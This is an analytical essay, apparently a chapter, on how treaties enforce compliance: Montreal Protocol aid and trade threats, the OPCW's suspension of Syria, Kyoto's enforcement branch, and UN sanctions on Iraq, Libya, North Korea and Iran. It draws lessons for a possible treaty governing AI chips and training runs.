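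If a state does not follow its plan, the parties can issue a caution or suspend its privileges under the treaty, including trade privileges. The treaty bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, and the parties can partly apply this ban to a member. Decisions on developing countries that are behind schedule typically warn that other parties may stop supplying the chemical in question, which is a serious threat to a country that still needs imported CFCs to run old refrigerators.

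Naming states has caused much less trouble here than under the Paris Agreement, probably in part because a named state usually gets a plan it helped write and often has access to funds. The Paris committee has no fund and little budget. It held its consultations by video because it could not afford to meet in person, and in 2026 it completed a guide to other places where governments might find support.

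### Russia misses the deadline

The procedure's first serious test came in May 1995, when Russia told the other parties that it would be unable to stop making and using CFCs by 1 January 1996 and asked for more time. Several other former communist states were in the same position. Russia had not formally reported itself, but the Implementation Committee treated its statement as a formal self-report.

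The parties refused to move the deadline. At their meeting in Vienna in December 1995 they recorded that Russia would probably be out of compliance in 1996, asked for a detailed phase-out plan and supported international funding for it. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to certain other former Soviet states. Russia objected, especially to the trade restrictions, but the parties adopted the decision.

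Russia counted as a developed country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. Its money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, which released payments only with the Implementation Committee's approval. In a 1998 study, the political scientist David Victor concluded that this control over funding gave the committee much of its influence. That same year, ten governments pledged $19 million to close Russia's production plants. The plants stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late, and in 2002 the parties recorded Russia's return to compliance.

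Patient dialogue alone does not explain the outcome in Russia, which was good by the standards of arms control and is often cited as a success for helping states. The help came with conditions and was backed by trade restrictions. Russia's economic collapse had also cut its CFC output steeply before the plants closed. Meanwhile, smugglers brought CFCs, some from Russia, into the United States and western Europe.

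### The CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal procedure depends heavily on what governments report, as the case of CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, later showed. Every country was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from small permitted uses, and reported production was close to zero. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

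That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues estimated emissions from eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of how the wind had carried the gas to them. Emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and the increase as a whole explained roughly half of the global rise. The rest may have come from regions that no station could observe well enough.

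In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production, and the country shut its last declared plants in 2007, ahead of schedule. The payments covered the known factories, but CFC-11 remained cheaper than the legal alternatives, so small producers still had a reason to make it in secret.

The parties never formally found China in breach over the emissions, and their 2018 and 2019 decisions about them did not name China. China's reported production was within the rules, and the procedure had no routine way to check that figure against atmospheric measurements. The Chinese government inspected foam companies across the country and closed some illegal producers, though it said the quantities it found were small.

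Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that global emissions had dropped by about a quarter, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to their level in 2008–2012. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level. Given the timing and location, Chinese enforcement most likely caused the drop, and public exposure most likely prompted the enforcement. Exposure was likely to work here because Beijing had little to gain from protecting scattered foam makers who were breaking Chinese law.

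### When help rewards delay

Help suits a state that wants to comply but lacks the means. It works best when compliance requires a single investment, such as converting a factory, and when donors can check the result before they pay the next instalment. Sudan is a better candidate for help with its missing climate plan than Argentina, which, as a G20 member, would struggle to argue that it lacked the staff to write one.

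Help rewards delay when late governments get more of it than punctual ones. Suppose donors help pay for closing a plant only in states that miss the deadline. If a government thinks it has a 60% chance of receiving $15 million by waiting, then waiting is worth $9 million to it, and it will miss the deadline unless being late costs it more than that.

The Multilateral Fund largely avoids this problem because a country qualifies based on its level of development and past use of the chemicals, whether or not it is late. Russia's case carried more risk because the donors paid to close the plants after the deadline. They could have reduced the risk by announcing from the start that the offer would shrink every year.

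Paying a polluter to stop can increase the pollution. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some factories earned tradable credits for destroying waste gases that warm the climate. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that plants in Russia raised their output of these gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by destroying more of them.

An AI treaty would have to deal with both states that cannot comply and states that choose not to. A government that cannot trace the chips on its territory might need trained inspectors and a registry, and a plan with yearly targets would suit it. A government that hosts a forbidden training run already has the means to comply, and paying it to stop would give others a reason to start one. The ozone layer could survive five more years of declining Russian production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but a recovery plan lasting years would come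 too late to stop a training run that lasts months, and developers can copy the finished model.

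## Suspending a state's rights under the treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have mostly used suspension as a threat, while the members of two other treaties have carried it out. Between 2008 and 2012 a committee under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, barred six countries from international emissions trading, and all six regained access within 27 months. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote, which Syria regained five years later under a different government.

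### Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention, which has 193 members, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They all meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties. Between meetings, an Executive Council of 41 members deals with compliance. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, carries out inspections.

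Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, gives the Conference three kinds of response.

| Paragraph | Situation | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The Council has asked a state to correct a compliance problem by a deadline, and the state has not done so | The Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights until it takes the necessary action |
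| 3 | Banned activities may seriously damage the convention's object and purpose | The Conference may recommend collective measures to the other members |
| 4 | The case is particularly grave | The Conference must bring it to the UN General Assembly and Security Council |

A state normally gets a request and a deadline before it loses any rights. The collective measures are only recommendations, so each government decides whether to follow them. The Conference tries to reach consensus, but if it cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the states voting for or against. The Council needs two-thirds of its whole membership, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

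### From the attacks to the suspension

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The Daily Journal reported that Bashar al-Assad's government joined to ward off airstrikes. Other countries helped remove and destroy the chemicals it declared, but chemical attacks in Syria continued.

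A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and later blamed Syria for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in the Security Council, according to The Trench, a disarmament website. The convention's members then moved the work to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

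The new investigators published their first report in April 2020. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, with sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March and with a chlorine cylinder that a helicopter dropped through the hospital roof on 25 March. The attacks affected at least 106 people, according to figures in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). Syria denied using chemical weapons.

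In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in Ltamenah, to declare all the chemical weapons and production sites it still had, and to resolve every open question about its original declaration. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of these things.

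The Conference suspended Syria's rights on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. It was the OPCW's first such action against a member (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). The motion won 85% of the votes cast for or against. If abstentions had counted, it would have won only 64% and failed. China and Russia were among the states that voted against it, many of which objected that the OPCW had become politicised and questioned the legitimacy of its investigators. Russia's UN ambassador said that Western governments wanted regime change. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW called the decision "a measured response".

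Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in any OPCW body. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria remained a member, bound by all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

In November 2023 the Conference used paragraph 3 for the first time. It recommended that members stop transfers to Syria of certain chemicals, and of manufacturing equipment and technology with both civilian and military uses (OPCW, 2023). The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions. A vote against by Syria would not have changed the result, since 69 to 11 is still 86%. The European Union and the United States already restricted such sales, so the recommendation could have the most effect in countries that did not.

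### Reinstatement after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including its investigation of past attacks, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and Syria's military opened an investigation, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

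Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three tasks. In May 2026, he reported that it had completed none. Of the 26 questions that the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 remained open. Quinn and Masterson had also reported 19 open questions in 2021, though not necessarily the same ones. Inspectors had visited just over 20 locations, while the Secretariat had information pointing to more than 100 that Syria had never declared.

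The members therefore changed the test. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The decision, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025), states that it creates no precedent. Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and on 9 July the Council restored its rights by consensus, although the 19 questions were still open. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall.

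In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). It was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. Syria is still subject to some "exceptional measures", and its delegation asked for a timetable for ending them at the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

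The members had good reasons to relax the condition. The new government could not quickly declare everything the old one had hidden, and withholding its vote would have penalised people who were helping the inspectors. But other governments can cite the decision regardless of its wording on precedent, and the next state to lose its rights may expect to bargain for easier terms. The members could have avoided making an exception by setting two separate conditions in 2021. Syria could then have regained its vote once it opened its sites and records, and its right to hold office once it settled the remaining questions.

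### What the suspension achieved in Syria

Assad's government remained in power for more than three and a half years after the suspension and completed none of the three tasks. In October 2025 the Council described "more than 11 years of obstruction from the former Syrian regime" in OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a period that includes all the time between the suspension and Assad's fall. The suspension can't be credited with ending the attacks either, because every attack that the OPCW's investigators had attributed to the government by April 2021 dated from 2018 or earlier.

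Syria's new government would probably have cooperated even if the country had never lost its vote, though the prospect of regaining its rights might have encouraged it. Syrian officials valued the restoration and thanked the Netherlands for helping to bring it about, but they were already admitting inspectors in March 2025, eight months before the Conference offered an easier way to regain those rights. They also had stronger reasons to cooperate. Assad had used the weapons against Syrians who opposed him, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, wanted better relations with the West. The day before the Council's decision, the United States announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, AP (2026) reported.

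The suspension recorded that most voting members held Syria responsible, and it may have warned other governments, though nobody can measure that. Syria also remained a party to the convention, so the new government inherited a duty to declare and destroy the weapons, and inspectors could start work without a new treaty.

Russia still disputes the case. In September 2026 its delegate told the Security Council that the Secretariat had dragged the matter out for over ten years to put pressure on Damascus, according to an unofficial transcript (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). He added that armed groups had controlled much of Syria and that some had used chemical weapons. Islamic State did use them, but this does not explain the latest finds well. The American delegate said the finds included M4000 aerial bombs, the type that investigators blamed for the sarin attacks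 on Ltamenah. Only the government had an air force that could drop them, and even if rebels had captured some, Assad's officials should have declared them in 2013.

### How Kyoto's enforcement branch worked

The Kyoto Protocol gave most developed countries a limit on their total emissions for 2008–2012. Each received allowances for that amount, one for every tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell its spare allowances, and one that emitted more could buy them or earn credits by paying for cuts abroad.

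This trade depended on accurate accounts. A country that failed to count 5 million tonnes of its emissions would appear to have 5 million more spare allowances, which it could sell even though nobody had cut emissions. Countries therefore had to run a sound national system for estimating emissions before they could trade.

Teams of experts reviewed each country's accounts every year. If they found a serious problem, they raised a "question of implementation", which usually went to the enforcement branch of the protocol's Compliance Committee. The branch had ten members, who served as individuals, not as government delegates. They tried to reach consensus. If they failed, a decision needed the support of three-quarters of those voting, including a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of the rest.

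The accused country could reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The branch then issued a preliminary finding, considered any further reply, and made a final decision. In Lithuania's case, the branch made a preliminary finding against the country's national system on 17 November 2011 and confirmed it on 21 December, two days after Lithuania's further reply, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012). Lithuania lost access to trading and submitted a repair plan in March 2012.

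In June 2012 Lithuania asked for its access back, but the branch refused because the problem remained. Reviewers visited at the end of September, and the branch restored access on 24 October, at 10:47:02 Greenwich Mean Time. The branch recorded every restoration that year to the second, so it was clear when a country could trade again.

The branch had trouble getting its members to attend. Four of its meetings in 2011–2012 lacked a quorum, and it had to collect the missing votes electronically. Funding under the protocol covered travel for only some members. The committee warned that this threatened members' independence, presumably because the others had to rely on their governments or employers to pay their fares.

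### Making up a shortfall at 1.3 times

The protocol had a separate penalty for exceeding an emissions limit. After the final review, countries had 100 days to buy allowances or credits to cover any excess. If a country still fell short, the branch would bar it from selling allowances, require a plan for future compliance, and deduct 1.3 times the excess from its limit in the next period.

Suppose a country has a limit of 500 million tonnes and emits 510 million. Its excess is 10 million tonnes, so the deduction is:

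10 million × 1.3 = 13 million tonnes

If its next limit is also 500 million tonnes, it may emit only 487 million. The deduction covers the 10 million tonnes it owed and a penalty of 3 million.

In effect, the country borrows allowances and repays them with interest. An extra 30% works out to about 5.4% a year over five years, or about 3.3% a year over eight. If the price of allowances falls by more than 23% in the meantime, the country saves money by waiting. For example, 10 million allowances at $20 each cost $200 million today, while 13 million at $15 each would cost $195 million later.

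The penalty disappears if the country accepts no limit for the next period, because there is then nothing to deduct the 13 million tonnes from. A country that does accept a limit can try to offset the penalty by negotiating a higher one. If it secures 513 million tonnes instead of 500 million, it still has 500 million after the deduction. The economist Scott Barrett raised both problems in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), before the protocol entered into force. He also noted that a country could keep postponing the debt without being made to pay. If it did not repay the 13 million tonnes in the next period, it would owe 16.9 million in the one after.

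The legal basis was also weak, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment to make such penalties binding, but the parties adopted them by an ordinary decision.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no limit for 2013–2020, and Canada withdrew from the protocol. The amendment that set the new limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The branch never applied the 1.3 rule to the first period. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol with limits complied, nine of them only by using allowances or credits from abroad. Most of the overall surplus came from the collapse of industry in former communist countries after 1990, so this good record is little help in judging whether the penalty would have deterred anyone.

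### The Kyoto cases

All the cases that the branch had taken up by the end of 2012 concerned accounting or reporting.

| Country | Problem | Finding | Penalty | Access restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | National system for estimating emissions | April 2008 | Loss of trading | November 2008 (7 months) |
| Canada | Registry of allowances not ready in time | None; branch closed the case in June 2008 | None | Never lost |
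| Croatia | Calculation of its emissions limit and reserve | November 2009 | Loss of trading | February 2012 (26 months) |
| Bulgaria | National system | June 2010 | Loss of trading | February 2011 (7 months) |
| Romania | National system | August 2011 | Loss of trading | July 2012 (10½ months) |
| Ukraine | National system | October 2011 | Loss of trading | March 2012 (5 months) |
| Lithuania | National system | December 2011 | Loss of trading | October 2012 (10 months) |
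| Slovakia | Lapses in parts of its national system | August 2012 | Repair plan only | Never lost |

The UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, also lists later cases concerning Ukraine for a second time, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein.

Greece's case was typical. Reviewers doubted that it could keep its national system running, its staff technically competent and its work on schedule. The branch suspended Greece on 17 April 2008. Greece submitted revised reports and plans in July and October and regained access on 13 November, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*.

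Croatia's dispute was more about law than competence. It had added 3.5 million tonnes to its emissions for the base year, 1990, relying on a decision governments had made under the older climate convention. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*, the reviewers said this decision did not apply to the protocol. Croatia's limit was 95% of its base-year emissions for each of five years, so the dispute concerned 3.5 × 0.95 × 5, or about 16.6 million tonnes of allowed emissions.

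Croatia appealed to the other parties but later withdrew the appeal. On 27 December 2011 it accepted the reviewers' figures, and six weeks later it could trade again. It could have ended the suspension much sooner by accepting the figures earlier. By the time it did, the recession had reduced its emissions, which probably made the extra allowances less valuable to it.

The prospect of trading again gave countries a reason to repair their accounts, but much of the effect may have come from the finding itself. Slovakia kept its right to trade and still submitted a repair plan 35 days after the final decision, sooner than Ukraine (57 days), Romania (68) and Lithuania (97), which had all lost theirs. Slovakia's problem was smaller, so the comparison does not prove that the penalty was useless, but it suggests that a government with little reason to keep bad accounts will often fix them once a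 respected body has identified the fault.

### Why suspension worked better under Kyoto

Suspension from trading could be expensive for a country with allowances to sell. If it had 50 million to spare at $10 each, a suspension would hold up $500 million of sales, far more than the cost of hiring a few statisticians. Ukraine had such a surplus and had sold some of it to Japan in 2009. A country with nothing to sell and no need to buy would have lost much less. Syria lost one vote among 193, in meetings where its side was already heavily outnumbered.

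The Kyoto countries also had a clearer way to regain their rights. Experts told them which parts of their accounts to fix and could then check the changes, and the countries could make them without admitting a crime. Syria's government would have had to reveal where it had made the weapons for attacks it denied carrying out. It would also have had to prove that it was hiding nothing else, which is difficult even for an honest government.

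The voting rules affected how easily each body could act. Suspending Syria required a two-thirds majority among states, many of which had alliances to protect. With 87 votes in favour, 44 votes against would have blocked the motion, so it would have failed if 29 of the 34 abstaining states had opposed it. Under Kyoto, a few individuals decided the case based on an expert report, and they could act quickly. Slovakia's case took 101 days from the committee's receipt of the experts' questions to the final decision, whereas the OPCW's members suspended Syria more than a year after the report on Ltamenah and four years after the attacks.

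These differences matter less than what each state had to give up to comply. Romania gained little from poor emissions accounts, but Assad used chemical weapons in a war for his own survival. By the inequality g ≤ p × L, losing a vote could never have outweighed a gain that large, and even losing a valuable right might not have. Kyoto's record therefore gives good reason to expect that suspension would persuade a state to repair a neglected chip registry, especially if the state could not import chips until it did. It gives much less reason to expect that suspension would stop a government from hosting a forbidden training run it considered vital.

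## Referral to the Security Council and economic sanctions

A treaty body can take away only the rights that the treaty gave. Heavier penalties, such as a ban on buying a state's oil, have to come from governments, acting alone or through the UN Security Council. The Council's binding decisions apply to every UN member, including states that never joined the treaty.

### From a finding to sanctions

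After the IAEA's Board of Governors finds a state non-compliant, it refers the case to the UN Security Council. The Council does not have to act, but to impose sanctions it must first determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of armed force, including a full or partial halt to trade, transport and communications with the state.

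Such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. Seven members without a veto can also block it by abstaining or voting against it. The Council normally then creates a sanctions committee and a panel of independent experts who look for violations. All fifteen members sit on the committee and decide by consensus, so even a temporary member can hold up its work. Each government must then enforce the measures on its own banks and companies.

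The Board can also delay a referral, because the agency's Statute sets no deadline for it. In September 2005 the American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, told the governors that the Statute required a report on Iran, according to Scoop's *U.S. Believes It Is Time To Report Iran to Security Council*. The governors found Iran non-compliant that month but did not report it until February 2006. They found Iran non-compliant again in June 2025, put off the report three times, and voted for it only in September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

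### Iraq

The harshest UN sanctions of recent decades were those on Iraq. The Security Council banned almost all trade with the country on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops entered Kuwait. After an American-led coalition drove the troops out, the ceasefire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so. IAEA inspectors dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission dealt with the rest.

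Iraq cooperated poorly with the inspectors. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons, so it could not later prove that they were gone. It did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons.

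The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year and abandoned its biological weapons programme by 1996. The group judged that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended but had no formal plan to do so.

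George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq* (2004) that the sanctions had worked by keeping most of Iraq's oil revenue out of the government's hands and blocking the imports it needed to rearm. Their argument is persuasive for the years after 1991, but the Gulf War and seven years of inspections also dismantled much of Iraq's weapons programs, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of the sanctions.

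The sanctions did much less to make Iraq cooperate, partly because the United States had stopped offering to lift them in return. A government has little to gain from a full confession if it expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does. The ceasefire resolution had promised to end the ban on Iraq's exports once Iraq met its weapons obligations, but in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end on those terms.

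### Libya

The UN sanctions on Libya concerned terrorism. In March 1992 the Council banned flights and arms sales to make Libya hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1993 it added a freeze on some assets and a ban on some oil equipment, but it never banned Libyan oil sales. Libya gave up the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. It ended them in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay the families up to $2.7 billion. Separate American sanctions, dating from the 1980s, remained.

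Libya had been buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. On 19 December Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the main nuclear equipment left the country within months. The IAEA Board found Libya non-compliant in March 2004, but it reported the case to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation.

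Officials in the Bush administration credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme. Flynt Leverett, who worked on the Middle East at the White House until 2003, instead credited years of negotiation and a clear American offer to end sanctions. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock found in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that sanctions and the threat of force both helped, but succeeded only once the United States stopped seeking to overthrow Gaddafi and offered him something in return. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the programme, argued that Libya lacked the engineers and institutions to make it work, so Gaddafi was giving up less than it seemed.

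Libya had offered in 1999 to discuss its chemical weapons, as the former American official Martin Indyk reported. Long sanctions with a clear way to end them explain that offer better than the war and the seized ship, which came later and may explain why Libya acted in 2003. Eight years after the deal, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who no longer had a weapons programme. North Korean officials have often cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

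### North Korea

The Board found North Korea non-compliant in April 1993. The Council asked the country to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the NPT but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but it collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused Pyongyang of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea declared its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The Board referred the case again the following month, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test.

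| North Korean test | Main measures the Council added in response |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear, October 2006 | Ban on heavy weapons and luxury goods |
| Nuclear, May 2009 | Wider arms ban, cargo inspections, a panel of experts |
| Nuclear, February 2013 | Limits on banking and on moving cash |
| Nuclear, January 2016 | Restrictions on coal and iron exports, inspection of all cargo |
| Nuclear, September 2016 | Yearly cap on coal exports |
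| Nuclear, September 2017 | Ban on textile exports, limits on oil imports |
| Long-range missile, November 2017 | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year, workers abroad to return within two years |

Until 2016, UN sanctions on North Korea mostly covered weapons, finance and luxuries, and the country could still earn money from coal. Later sanctions were far heavier, and the South Korean trade agency KOTRA estimated that the North's exports fell by about 86% in 2018, to roughly $240 million. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un asked President Trump to lift the main sanctions imposed since 2016 in exchange for closing the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and Trump refused. The request suggests that the heavier sanctions hurt. But by then North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and missiles that could probably reach the United States, and Kim was not offering to give up its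 existing weapons or missiles.

Russia and China vetoed further sanctions on North Korea in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate. The existing sanctions remain in force because ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

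### Iran and the 2015 deal

Russia and China voted in favour when the Board reported Iran in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. These covered nuclear and missile goods, arms, listed banks and companies, and the foreign assets of people in the programme. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by late 2013.

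The heaviest economic pressure came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's crude exports fell by about half between 2011 and 2013. Iranians elected a president who promised to get sanctions lifted, and in July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It agreed to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and, for fifteen years, to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, with enrichment capped at 3.67%.

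The oil sanctions very likely led Iran to negotiate, but the six governments had also dropped their demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019 and was enriching to 60% by April 2021.

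### How the snapback worked

Western governments wanted a snapback in the 2015 deal because they thought Russia or China might otherwise protect Iran if it cheated. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be a significant failure to carry out the deal. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days of the notice to keep them lifted.

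| | Ordinary procedure | Snapback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| If the resolution fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| A veto helps | The accused state's friends | Its accusers |

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, among other measures, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

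The drafters had left room for dispute over the snapback in two ways. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. The power was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it by then or lose it. If the snapback had been permanent, they could have waited while talks continued.

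Iran, Russia and China deny that the snapback was valid. According to Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, they hold that Resolution 2231 and all its measures ended on the expiry date, while the Europeans hold that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions did. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) quotes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran repeated its view. The resolution's text favours the Europeans, because it let a participant start the process on its own judgement that another had failed to meet its commitments, but this does not make Russia or China enforce the sanctions.

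It also left the monitoring of the sanctions open to obstruction, because the negotiators had protected only the sanctions' return from a veto. By July 2026 the members had still not agreed on a chair for the Iran sanctions committee, Security Council Report (2026) noted. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that they never appointed the expert panel either, because that required consensus. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it. France suggested that Western governments might form a monitoring team like the one for North Korea, AP reported.

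### Iran from the June 2025 vote to December 2026

The Board's finding of 12 June 2025 concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants and ended inspections there. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day.

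A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. A ceasefire followed in April, and the United States and Iran reached a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The agreement soon collapsed over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

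On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, voted against this one, as did Niger. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged it unlikely that the Council would act, and no new UN sanctions had been reported by early December. The Council also had little left to threaten, because its earlier sanctions had returned a year before and Iran was under an American naval blockade.

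Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency thinks more than 200 kg of it remains at one site. On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September and no other facility since. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

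Iran says it will accept verification as part of a wider settlement. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 4 December President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was ready for dialogue, but mediation had largely stalled, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s president says country is ready for dialogue with US*.

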